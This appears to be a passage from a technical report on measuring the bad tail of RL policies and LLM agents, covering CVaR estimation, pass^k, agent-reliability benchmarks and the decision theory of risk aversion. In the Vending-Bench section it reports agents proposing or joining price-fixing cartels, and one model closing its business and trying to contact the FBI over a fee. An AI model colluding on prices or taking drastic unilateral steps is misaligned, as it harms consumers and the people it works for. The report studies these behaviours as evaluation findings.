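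Tied scores can cause a much larger error. The estimator in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds up every score no higher than the estimated VaR and divides by the intended tail size, αn. (The paper's α is 1 − α in this report's notation, so setting the paper's α to 0 gives the ordinary mean.) This works for continuous scores when αn is a whole number. But if ten trajectories of policy A produce one score of 2 and nine of 10, the estimated VaR at α = 0.2 is the second-lowest score, 10. All ten scores then count, and the formula gives 92/2 = 46, even though the policy never scores above 10. Averaging the two lowest scores gives 6. If αn is not a whole number, the last score in the tail should count only in part.

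If the shape of the distribution is known, every trajectory can help estimate CVaR, not only those in the tail. For normal scores, CVaR(0.05) is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations, and estimating those two numbers takes about half as many trajectories as averaging the tail. (The paper discussed next multiplies the mean by an extra factor in this formula. This must be an error, because adding 1 to every score has to raise CVaR by exactly 1.) This method is unreliable when the assumed shape is wrong. For policy A at α = 0.2, the normal formula gives 3.9 instead of 2.

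### Error bounds for light and heavy tails

A concentration bound limits the probability that an estimate is off by more than some amount ε. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, prove such bounds for independent scores with a continuous distribution. For light tails in the strict sense, and for errors that are not too large, their bound in the notation used here is

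P(error > ε) ≤ 6 · exp(−c · n · α² · ε² / (2(σ² + VaR²)))

where σ measures the spread of the scores and c is a constant that depends on the distribution. Halving the acceptable error therefore requires four times as many trajectories, while demanding more confidence is cheap, because the probability falls exponentially with n.

The bound is less useful for choosing n in a particular experiment. The constant c depends partly on how densely scores lie around the VaR, which the researcher does not know. The bound also overstates how much n must grow as α shrinks. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the required n by 100 under the bound, but by only about 6 for normally distributed scores. Adding 1,000 to every score also loosens the bound through the VaR term, although the actual error stays the same.

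For heavy tails, Prashanth and colleagues need a known limit u on the average of |X|^p, for some p above 1 and at most 2. They also change the estimator so that it ignores any score whose size exceeds a limit that grows with the number of trajectories so far. The bound becomes

P(error > ε) ≤ 8 · exp(−c · n · (αε)^(p/(p−1)))

The dependence on ε is the same as for light tails when p = 2, the case of finite variance, but much worse for smaller p.

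| p | Power of ε | Extra trajectories needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | 3 | 8 times as many |
| 1.25 | 5 | 32 times as many |
| 1.1 | 11 | 2,048 times as many |

Ignoring extreme scores helps keep an estimate stable but is awkward in a safety test. With p = 2, u = 100 and a confidence setting of 95%, a loss of 50 is ignored if it occurs before the 75th trajectory.

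Bounded returns are light-tailed, but their tails can still be hard to estimate. The policy that occasionally scores −1,000 has bounded returns, and 200 trajectories were far too few to estimate its tail.

### Trajectories, environments and training runs

Collecting more trajectories helps reveal the tail only if whatever causes the failures varies across them. Scores can differ between trajectories of one trained policy, between environments, and between policies trained with the same algorithm in separate runs.

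Two algorithms can both fail on 10% of trajectories overall in different ways. Every policy trained by the steady algorithm fails on 10% of its trajectories. The erratic algorithm produces a perfect policy in nine out of ten training runs and a policy that always fails in the tenth. In 1,000 trajectories from one trained policy, the steady algorithm will produce about 100 failures. The erratic algorithm has a 90% chance of producing none, and in that case a million more trajectories from the same policy would still contain no failures.

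For the erratic algorithm, the n in the 3/n rule is the number of training runs. Five runs produce no bad policies 59% of the time, and even when all five are good, the upper bound on the share of bad policies is 45%. This uncertainty matters to anyone who plans to retrain or wants to recommend the algorithm, but someone deploying one particular policy can test that policy thoroughly instead.

The same applies to environments. If they are known, as in the sloped gridworld, the researcher can choose how many trajectories to run in each. That map's histogram used 200 trajectories. Running 100 on each slope and weighting the results 80/20 would have described the hard slope better without adding trajectories. If the environments are a sample from a larger class, seeing the tail depends on how many environments the researcher has sampled.

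### What standard reports include

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed metrics that separate several of these sources. For each source, they measure ordinary spread with the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the bad tail with CVaR.

| Source of variation | Ordinary spread | Bad tail |
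|---|---|---|
| Time, within one training run | IQR of score changes in a sliding window | CVaR of drops between evaluations, and of falls from the best score so far |
| Training runs | IQR across runs | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Trajectories of one trained policy | IQR across trajectories | CVaR across trajectories |

The IQR alone would be a poor guide to bad trajectories. It is 0 for both policy A and policy B, whereas CVaR(0.2) distinguishes the two policies. Policy A's bad fifth doesn't affect the IQR because it lies entirely below the 25th percentile.

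Chan and colleagues applied the metrics to five algorithms on continuous-control tasks and four on 60 Atari games. The algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. To combine tasks with different reward scales, they ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks. The average rank shows which algorithm has the worse tail but not how bad that tail is, so they also advise looking at each task separately. They suggest dividing a trained policy's metrics by its median score, but this doesn't work for the jackpot policy, whose median is 0.

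A more common summary today is the interquartile mean (IQM), which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the run scores and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended it for comparing algorithms. They wanted a statistic that works with few training runs, because five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 GPU-days. Most papers used three to ten runs. On Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with little training data, Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times and found that median scores took about 50 to 100 runs to become reliable, while the IQM took far fewer.

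However, the IQM is poorly suited to detecting bad trajectories because it discards the lowest scores. If 20% of training runs score 2 and the rest score 10, the IQM is 10, and it would still be 10 if the bad runs scored −1,000. Ranked by IQM, this algorithm would place above one with policy B's scores, whose IQM is 8.5.

In the Atari 100k study, each run's score was already the mean return over 100 episodes. If every training run produced policy A, each run would score about 8.4, give or take 0.3, and a reader couldn't tell from those scores that a fifth of the episodes went badly.

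Agarwal and colleagues also recommend two measures that keep the low scores. A performance profile plots the share of runs scoring above each threshold, which makes the lower tail of the runs visible. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a target, counting scores above the target as zero shortfall. It depends heavily on the target. Policies A and B never score above 10, so with a target of 10 the gap is 10 minus the mean, which is 1.6 for both. With a target of 8, the gap is 1.2 for policy A and 0 for policy B. To show bad trajectories, both measures would have to be computed from the scores of individual trajectories instead of averages.

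Current practice varies. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows a common pattern. It averages each run's returns over the last 10% of training, takes the IQM over all runs, and computes a confidence interval from 2,000 bootstrap resamples. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses several of Chan and colleagues' metrics, including CVaR over the trajectories of each trained policy.

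A bootstrap confidence interval does not reliably describe the tail, because it uses only the scores already observed. The method draws new batches from those scores, with replacement, and recalculates the summary each time. If the original batch contains no failures, none of the resampled batches will contain one, so the bootstrap interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 0%. The 3/n rule is much more informative in this case because it gives an upper bound above zero.

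### Counting repeated successes

Similar questions arise with language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing messages and calling software tools. Each attempt at a task is a trajectory, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Most benchmarks report the mean success rate. Android Developers' *Android Bench 2.0*, for example, gives the average share of 30 programming tasks that each model solved across all runs, with a confidence range.

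Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. It differs from the older pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the agent succeeds c times in n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

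where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, which is too high on average.

Two agents with a mean success rate of 0.8 can have very different values of pass^k. For example, one might succeed on each task 80% of the time, while the other always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest.

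| | 80% on every task | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success (pass^1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^2 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| pass^8 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| pass@8 | above 0.999 | 0.80 |

CVaR cannot separate these agents, because their pooled attempts have the same distribution of 80% successes and 20% failures. They differ in how the variance divides between and within tasks. Pass^2 measures this directly, because it equals the square of the mean success rate plus the variance of success rates between tasks. For the all-or-nothing agent, that is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

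When two agents have the same mean, the one with the lower pass^k is sometimes better. If someone can easily check each result and retry, the agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task will eventually finish them all, while the all-or-nothing agent will never finish a fifth of them. The all-or-nothing agent is better when a failed attempt does lasting damage, because its failures are predictable once someone knows which tasks cause them.

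*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k equals pass^1 to the power k when attempts are independent. This holds for a single task, but when pass^k is averaged over tasks of different difficulty, it is higher than the formula gives, even if all attempts are independent.

The gap was large in the first results for τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. An agent talks to a user played by another language model, follows a company policy and changes records in a database. An attempt succeeds only if the final database is correct and the user received the required information. On 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been quite reliable on some tasks and poor on others. Yao and colleagues set the agent's sampling temperature to 0, which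 removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words, and the user's to 1, so much of the variation probably came from users phrasing the same request differently.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the mean success rate so that agents of different ability are easier to compare. At k = 8, this ratio is 0.21 for the first agent above and 1 for the second. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, it was about 0.4.

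Pass^k has sampling error too. If a researcher runs each of 115 tasks eight times, every task contributes either 0 or 1 to pass^8, and an estimate of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Errors in the benchmark can also distort the result, because a wrong answer key can make a reliable agent appear to fail a task consistently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues report in the study discussed next that an earlier review found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks.

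### How consistent recent agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times per task on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. For a task with success rate p, they define outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

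Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also covers how well an agent handles changes in wording and software faults and how well it predicts its own success, rose only slightly over the 24 months. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

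If anything, five runs make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds on exactly half its attempts has a true consistency of 0, but the estimate from five runs averages 0.2, because five attempts can't split evenly and sometimes all succeed or all fail. An agent that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score, so the score is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

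Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score. They call violations a "tail phenomenon" and warn that averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But their separate safety score is also an average. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the mean severity, where a minor violation has severity 0.25 and a serious one has severity 1. An agent with serious violations in 1% of trajectories and an agent with minor ones in 4% both score 0.99. Their chart of violations by severity is more informative, but the number of tasks limits how low a violation rate it can establish. Five runs without a violation on each of 26 tasks would put an upper bound of about 2.3% on the violation rate if all 130 trajectories were independent. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, there would be only 26 independent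 observations and the bound would be about 11%.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. It compares two versions of an agent with paired tests on the same tasks. McNemar's test compares how many tasks became consistently solved with how many stopped being so. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the number of successes per task, so it can also detect an improvement from two successes in five to four. Whether a task counts as consistently solved depends on the number of runs, however. A task that an agent solves 80% of the time would count as consistently solved in 51% of three-run tests but only 17% of eight-run tests, so studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable.

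*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses such measures to advise the financial industry. It recommends doing more runs where results vary or mistakes are costly, and reporting success, rule violations, error severity and recovery separately instead of as one composite score. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing starts.

### Running a business five times

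Long tasks with a wide range of scores give results more like the returns in earlier sections. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent manages a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and published the worst result as well as the mean.

| Agent | Mean final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
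| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest mean, but it increased its net worth in only three of five runs, compared with four of five for o3-mini. In its shortest run, it tried to stock products that had not yet arrived, decided to close the business and then tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. All the models had runs that went off course in similar ways, and the models rarely recovered.

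The worst of five runs is only a rough measure of how badly a run can go. If a type of failure happens in 20% of runs, about a third of five-run experiments will miss it. Backlund and Petersson also point out that the worst of five runs isn't comparable to the human result, which comes from a single run and so had fewer chances to go wrong.

Scores have since risen greatly, but the headline result now contains less information about the tail. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the task harder, with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and ranks models by their average bank balance after a simulated year. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182 ± $2,094.

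The estimate for bad runs depends on whether the ± in those figures is a standard deviation or a standard error. Suppose the results are roughly normal. If $2,094 is the standard deviation across Claude Opus 5's runs, the worst 5% of runs would average about $6,900. If it is the standard error of the mean, the standard deviation is √5 times as large, and the worst 5% would average about $1,500.

The mean alone only loosely limits how many runs could end with nothing here, because the scores are far below the maximum. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page quotes an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. If that is roughly the maximum, the bound from the first section allows up to 75% of GPT-6 Astra's runs to end with nothing. Five runs make such a high rate very unlikely, but they can't rule out a rate of 20%.

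Cost is one reason for the small samples. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), one simulated year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. The 299 runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs would cost about $31,000 with Sol and $242,000 with Astra.

The same post shows how a small sample can support a comparison between two models without guaranteeing how either will behave. In a version of the task where several agents compete, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 did so in none of four. If the two models were equally prone to collude, the chance of a split this extreme in that direction would be 1 in 210, although the models also faced different rivals. Four games without collusion are still compatible with a rate as high as 53%. Opus 5.5 considered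 and rejected collusion about thirty times, which is further evidence of restraint, but decisions within one game are not independent. In other simulations, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and even this larger sample gives a wide 95% confidence interval of 43% to 95%.

In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* published the result of every run in a test where three models each devised and started five real businesses. Each business had $1,000 in starting capital, and the models worked without human help, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). All 15 businesses lost money.

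| Model | Mean | Median | Worst business | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$89 | −$64 | −$254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$203 | −$134 | −$503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$256 | −$273 | −$311 | 1 |

Claude Fable 5.2 ranks second by mean and by median but last by worst business. That business, a same-day printer of funeral programmes, accounts for half of the model's total loss. The other four lost $128 on average and none lost more than $177, so the model's last place is due to a single trajectory.

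## When maximising the mean is reasonable

Maximising the mean is usually reasonable when scores add up over many independent trajectories and only the total matters. A bad tail is a reason to reject a policy with a good mean only if bad trajectories do harm that good ones can't make up for.

Policy A scores 10 on 80% of trajectories and 2 on the rest. Its total over 100 independent trajectories averages 840. A single score has a standard deviation of 3.2, and the variances of independent scores add, so the standard deviation of the total is 3.2 × √100 = 32. The worst fifth of these totals average about 795, or 7.95 per trajectory, whereas the worst fifth of single trajectories average 2. The worst fifth of policy B's totals average about 837, so its worst-fifth advantage over policy A shrinks from 6 points per trajectory to about 0.4.

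On a single trajectory, a policy that always scores 8 has a far better CVaR(0.2) than policy A, at 8 against 2. After about 125 trajectories, policy A's total has the better CVaR(0.2). After 1,000, the chance that policy A has the lower total is less than 1 in 10,000.

Johanna Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) describes a rescue centre that can attend only one of two accidents. It will certainly save one person at the first, and has a 50% chance of saving three people at the second but otherwise saves nobody. Thoma thinks someone who faces this choice once can reasonably take the certain rescue. But over 100 independent choices, always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100.

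This reasoning applies only when scores are added together. In the compounding coin toss they multiply, and the delivery robot earns nothing after its first disaster, so a long series doesn't make maximising the mean reasonable in either case.

### When bad trajectories come together

Suppose policy A's score depends entirely on the environment, which has a 20% chance of being hard, and the agent stays in the same environment for all 100 trajectories. The total is then 1,000 with probability 80% and 200 with probability 20%. The mean total is still 840, but running 100 trajectories gives no more protection against a hard environment than running one.

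Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If every pair of trajectories has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total over n trajectories is

σ · √(n · (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score.

| Correlation between trajectories | Standard deviation of policy A's total over 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.01 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 106 |
| 1 | 320 |

If the correlation between trajectories is 0.1, averaging over 100 of them smooths out luck only about as well as averaging over nine independent ones. Adding more trajectories can never smooth it out better than ten independent ones would.

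Copies of one agent can easily have correlated failures. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200. The chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250 is only about 0.7%. Thoma assumes that the outcomes are independent and the probabilities are right. But if the software underestimates the chance of a crash, every car makes the same mistake. If the true chance were 0.2%, changing lanes would kill 400 people on average.

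### When scores belong to different people

If 100 people each get one trajectory from policy A, about 20 of them get a score of 2, and the high total doesn't help them. If the scores represent money, rather than something that can't be shared, such as injuries, all 100 people could pool their scores and split the total equally, which would give each person about 8.4 with a standard deviation of 0.32.

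It also matters whether everyone faces the same risk. Policy A might give each person a 20% chance of a bad trajectory, or it might always fail the same 20 people because they live in the hard environment. The mean and CVaR can be the same in both cases. Thoma points out that expected utility has a similar limitation. If one of two people must suffer a harm, choosing the victim outright has the same expected utility as tossing a fair coin, though the coin seems fairer. A designer who cares about this has to compare average scores between people or groups, because lowering α won't reveal the difference.

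### Risk aversion as a curved utility

Under expected utility theory, an agent can be cautious and still maximise a mean, because it maximises the mean utility of the return, u(R), instead of the mean return. If u is concave, each extra point of return adds less utility than the one before, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it.

With u(R) = √R, policy A has a mean utility of 2.81, which is the utility of a guaranteed return of 7.9. Policy B has a mean utility of 2.90, equivalent to a guaranteed return of 8.4. An agent that maximises mean utility therefore chooses policy B, although both policies have the same mean return. A designer can train such an agent with ordinary methods by giving it √R as a single reward at the end of the trajectory.

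A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Bowling and colleagues use in their analysis of the reward hypothesis, justifies maximising mean utility. A person's preferences satisfy the four classical axioms, including independence, exactly when they rank every option by the mean of some utility function u. Anyone who accepts these axioms should express their caution through the choice of u and still maximise its mean.

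But concave utility seems to describe only one kind of caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* compares two people who prefer one cup of coffee to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first cup but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only with a concave utility function, which misdescribes how much the second person would enjoy another cup.

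The same problem arises when a reward already measures what the designer values. If every life counts equally, the rescue centre's utility is linear in lives saved, and it must take the gamble even if the chance of saving three is only 34%. Economists often avoid this conclusion by treating utility as whatever function fits a person's choices. Thoma observes that AI designers usually use the term in a stronger sense, to mean how well the agent achieves its goals, which does not allow for further caution.

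Concave utility is also awkward to apply to both small and large stakes. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if people who maximise expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

### Samuelson's bet

In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, challenged the idea that repetition makes a bad gamble good. Samuelson had offered some lunch companions a coin toss that paid $200 if they won and cost $100 if they lost. One refused, explaining that "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but offered to take 100 such bets. The 100 bets have a mean gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04% chance of a loss. (Compared with the certain rescue, Thoma's gamble gains two lives or loses one, so it is the same bet in lives.)

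Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility, and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach, must also refuse the whole series. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, taking the last one lowers their expected utility, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

For a person with exponential utility and λ = −0.0053 per dollar, one bet is as bad as losing $4.23, and 100 bets are as bad as losing $423. Over 100 bets, the chance of losing money falls almost to zero, but the worst possible loss grows to $10,000, and this utility function weights large losses very heavily.

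The theorem depends on the condition about every level of wealth. Suppose a person counts each dollar above their present wealth once and each dollar below it 2.5 times. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250 = −25, so they refuse it. Two bets are worth +25, so they accept. Samuelson warned in a footnote that the theorem doesn't cover someone who would accept a single bet once richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility, and Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, revisits the question for people who grow less cautious as they get richer.

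Samuelson thought the lunch companion should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. Together these have the same $50 mean as the single large bet, but a standard deviation of $15 instead of $150. A smooth utility function is nearly straight over a small enough range, so anyone who maximises expected utility will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough. For a trained agent, this supports maximising the mean when each trajectory makes only a small difference to the person who bears the result. Having many trajectories isn't enough if each one can do serious damage.

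Choosing whichever option is more likely to end ahead does not always work either. Samuelson shows that this rule can rank options in a cycle. Let X give a small gain with probability 51% and a large loss otherwise, and let Z give a small loss with probability 51% and a large gain otherwise. X probably beats doing nothing, and doing nothing probably beats Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X 74% of the time.

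### Weighting outcomes by rank

Rank-dependent theories let the weight of an outcome depend on its place between worst and best as well as its probability. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises one from a 2013 book. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. With outcomes in order from x₁ to xₙ,

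REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(X ≥ xᵢ)) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summed from i = 2 to n

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as p² is, an improvement that occurs in fewer cases gets less weight relative to its probability. The coffee drinker who wants to be sure of a cup can now have a linear utility and a convex r.

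CVaR is an extreme case, with u(x) = x and

r(p) = 0 for p up to 1 − α, and (p − (1 − α))/α above that

At α = 0.2, an improvement limited to the best 80% of trajectories has no weight. The formula gives 2 + r(0.8) · 8 for policy A and 8 + r(0.8) · 0.5 for policy B.

| Rule | r(0.8) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| r(p) = p² | 0.64 | 7.12 | 8.32 |
| CVaR(0.5) | 0.6 | 6.8 | 8.3 |
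| CVaR(0.2) | 0 | 2 | 8 |

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives an equivalent formula in which CVaR is the lowest mean obtainable by reweighting the outcomes, with no weight above 1/α times the original. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth gets five times its usual weight. CVaR approaches the worst possible score as α approaches 0 (*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, 2023).

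CVaR is harder to defend than milder rank-dependent rules because it gives zero weight to outcomes above its cutoff. Raising policy A's good score from 10 to 11 makes no outcome worse, yet CVaR(0.2) stays at 2. Under the rank-dependent rule with r(p) = p², the value rises from 7.12 to 7.76.

### A violation of independence

CVaR can break the independence axiom, as in the earlier coin-flip example, because mixing two options with the same third option can reverse their ranking. At α = 0.2, compare a certain 6 with a lottery that gives 10 with probability 90% and 0 otherwise. Then let a fair coin decide whether each option is kept or replaced with a certain 20.

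| Option | Worst fifth of outcomes | CVaR(0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 6 | All 6 | 6 |
| Lottery | Half 0, half 10 | 5 |
| Certain 6, mixed with 20 | All 6 | 6 |
| Lottery, mixed with 20 | A quarter 0, three quarters 10 | 7.5 |

Judged by the average of the worst fifth of outcomes, the certain 6 is better than the lottery before mixing and worse afterwards. Mixing halves the probability of a 0 from 10% to 5%, so the worst fifth contains fewer 0s and more 10s. The lottery has the higher mean both before mixing (9 to 6) and afterwards (14.5 to 13).

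This reversal can lead an agent to give up reward unnecessarily. Suppose the coin is tossed first. Tails gives 20, while heads lets the agent choose between the certain 6 and the lottery. Before the toss, the agent prefers to take the lottery on heads, but if it re-evaluates CVaR after heads, it will take the 6. An agent that predicts this would give up 1 point in every outcome to bind itself to the lottery, because the CVaR would then be 6.5 instead of 6. It could have kept that point by sticking to its original plan. The same agent would also give up reward to avoid learning the result of the toss before choosing.

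### Is independence worth keeping?

Critics of rank-dependent theories see such losses as proof of irrationality. Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that Buchak's theory can lead people to choose a strategy when another available one is better in every state of the world. Gustafsson, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, examines arguments of this type and finds that different versions of independence need different assumptions to support them.

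One reply is resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and keeping to it. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that a rank-dependent person's choices over time are rational if they use either resolute choice or sophisticated choice, which means predicting their later decisions and planning around them. Briggs disputes the claim about sophisticated choice, and the example of the agent that gives up 1 point to bind itself shows why.

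Resolute choice is easier for a trained agent than for a person, because the designer can fix the whole policy in advance. Training on the CVaR of whole trajectories does this, provided the agent can remember what it needs to carry out the plan. But after heads, the agent must take the lottery because of a 20 it can no longer win. This conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle in *Money-Pump Arguments* that only the parts of a decision that are still reachable should affect what is rational now. A defender of resolute choice can answer that the plan limits the risk over the whole trajectory, and the 20 was part of that risk.

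Giving up independence also makes decisions harder to calculate. Briggs objects that parts of a plan no longer have stable values, so a person can't simplify a problem by solving its parts separately. The Bellman equation depends on this simplification. For CVaR, researchers tried to restore the simplification by tracking a running risk level alongside the state, but *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) finds that the resulting value can overestimate a policy's true CVaR.

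The main evidence against independence is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility. Buchak's formula produces both with r(p) = p² and square-root utility. CVaR(0.2) produces only the first choice. It is $1 million for the certain option and $950,000 for the gamble, but $0 for both options in the second pair.

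Defenders of expected utility can reply that getting nothing after turning down a certain million includes regret, which makes it worse than getting nothing without having had that choice. Once regret counts, the choices no longer violate the axiom. But a theory that can redescribe outcomes freely may rule out hardly any choice. Rank-dependent theory has its own difficulty with the paradox. *Risk writ large* describes the gambles as part of a person's whole uncertain future, and finds that on one natural version Buchak's model becomes risk-seeking.

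Another argument for the mean, from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, treats an option's value as an estimate of its result. Buchak illustrates it with two bets on a coin toss, one that pays 100 on heads and one that pays 100 on tails. The mean values each bet at 50, while the cautious weighting r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, the squared errors of the two estimates add up to 5,000 for the mean and 6,250 for the cautious weighting. Buchak responds that worse estimates don't lead a cautious person to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse. CVaR is also a poor forecast of a policy's score, but its purpose is to rank policies.

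The argument over independence is therefore a reason for a designer to prefer expected utility when a suitable utility function u is available, and to fix the whole policy in advance when one isn't. It does not show how cautious the agent should be.

### Who should choose α

An experiment can show what a given α gains and loses, as the sweep over α did on the two slopes, but choosing between the results is a value judgement. One way to make that judgement concrete is to ask a person which guaranteed score they would consider as good as policy A. For α of at least 0.2, policy A's CVaR is 10 − 1.6/α, so a person who answers 6 has an α of 0.4, and one who answers 8 has an α of 0.8. Such answers need checking. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) warns that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones and that different ways of asking give inconsistent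 results.

Whose attitude to risk should count depends partly on whom the agent acts for. Thoma contrasts users, who may face a risky choice once, with designers and regulators, who decide thousands of such choices together. A user can reasonably want caution, but cautious settings in every self-driving car would almost certainly mean more deaths overall. Risk-neutral settings would avoid those extra deaths but impose choices that many users would reject. Thoma argues that a designer has to settle on one perspective, since no single setting suits both. Her case for risk-neutrality from the designer's perspective is strong when failures are independent and the total is what matters. Designers also have reasons for caution when cars share software faults or when harms always fall on the same people.

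Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly distinguish representatives from tools. An assistant that sends emails in someone's name should take the risks that person would take. For a tool, the developer can offer a few levels of risk and publish the record of each, as investment firms do. In their example, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew by 8.1% a year in a conservative portfolio and 10.0% in an aggressive one, with maximum losses of 14% and 44%.

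When nobody knows what the user wants, Buchak's rule is to assume the most cautious attitude within reason. A carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to fix the seatbelts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can also harm people by denying them good outcomes, as when a client misses years of investment growth because of an overcautious adviser. The default should therefore depend on how the harm from a bad outcome compares with the loss from missing a good one. A low α makes sense when a bad trajectory causes an injury and a good one saves a few minutes, but less so when both change the same bank balance.

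The score to which α applies matters as much as α itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a passenger who hates being late, whose car calculates that driving 30 miles per hour over the limit is the surest way to arrive on time. Applying a low α to lateness makes this car more dangerous. Resource limits matter too. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when their resources run out. This limit changes how much risk is worth taking, even for an agent that only maximises expected utility. The person who uses the agent may not face the same limit.

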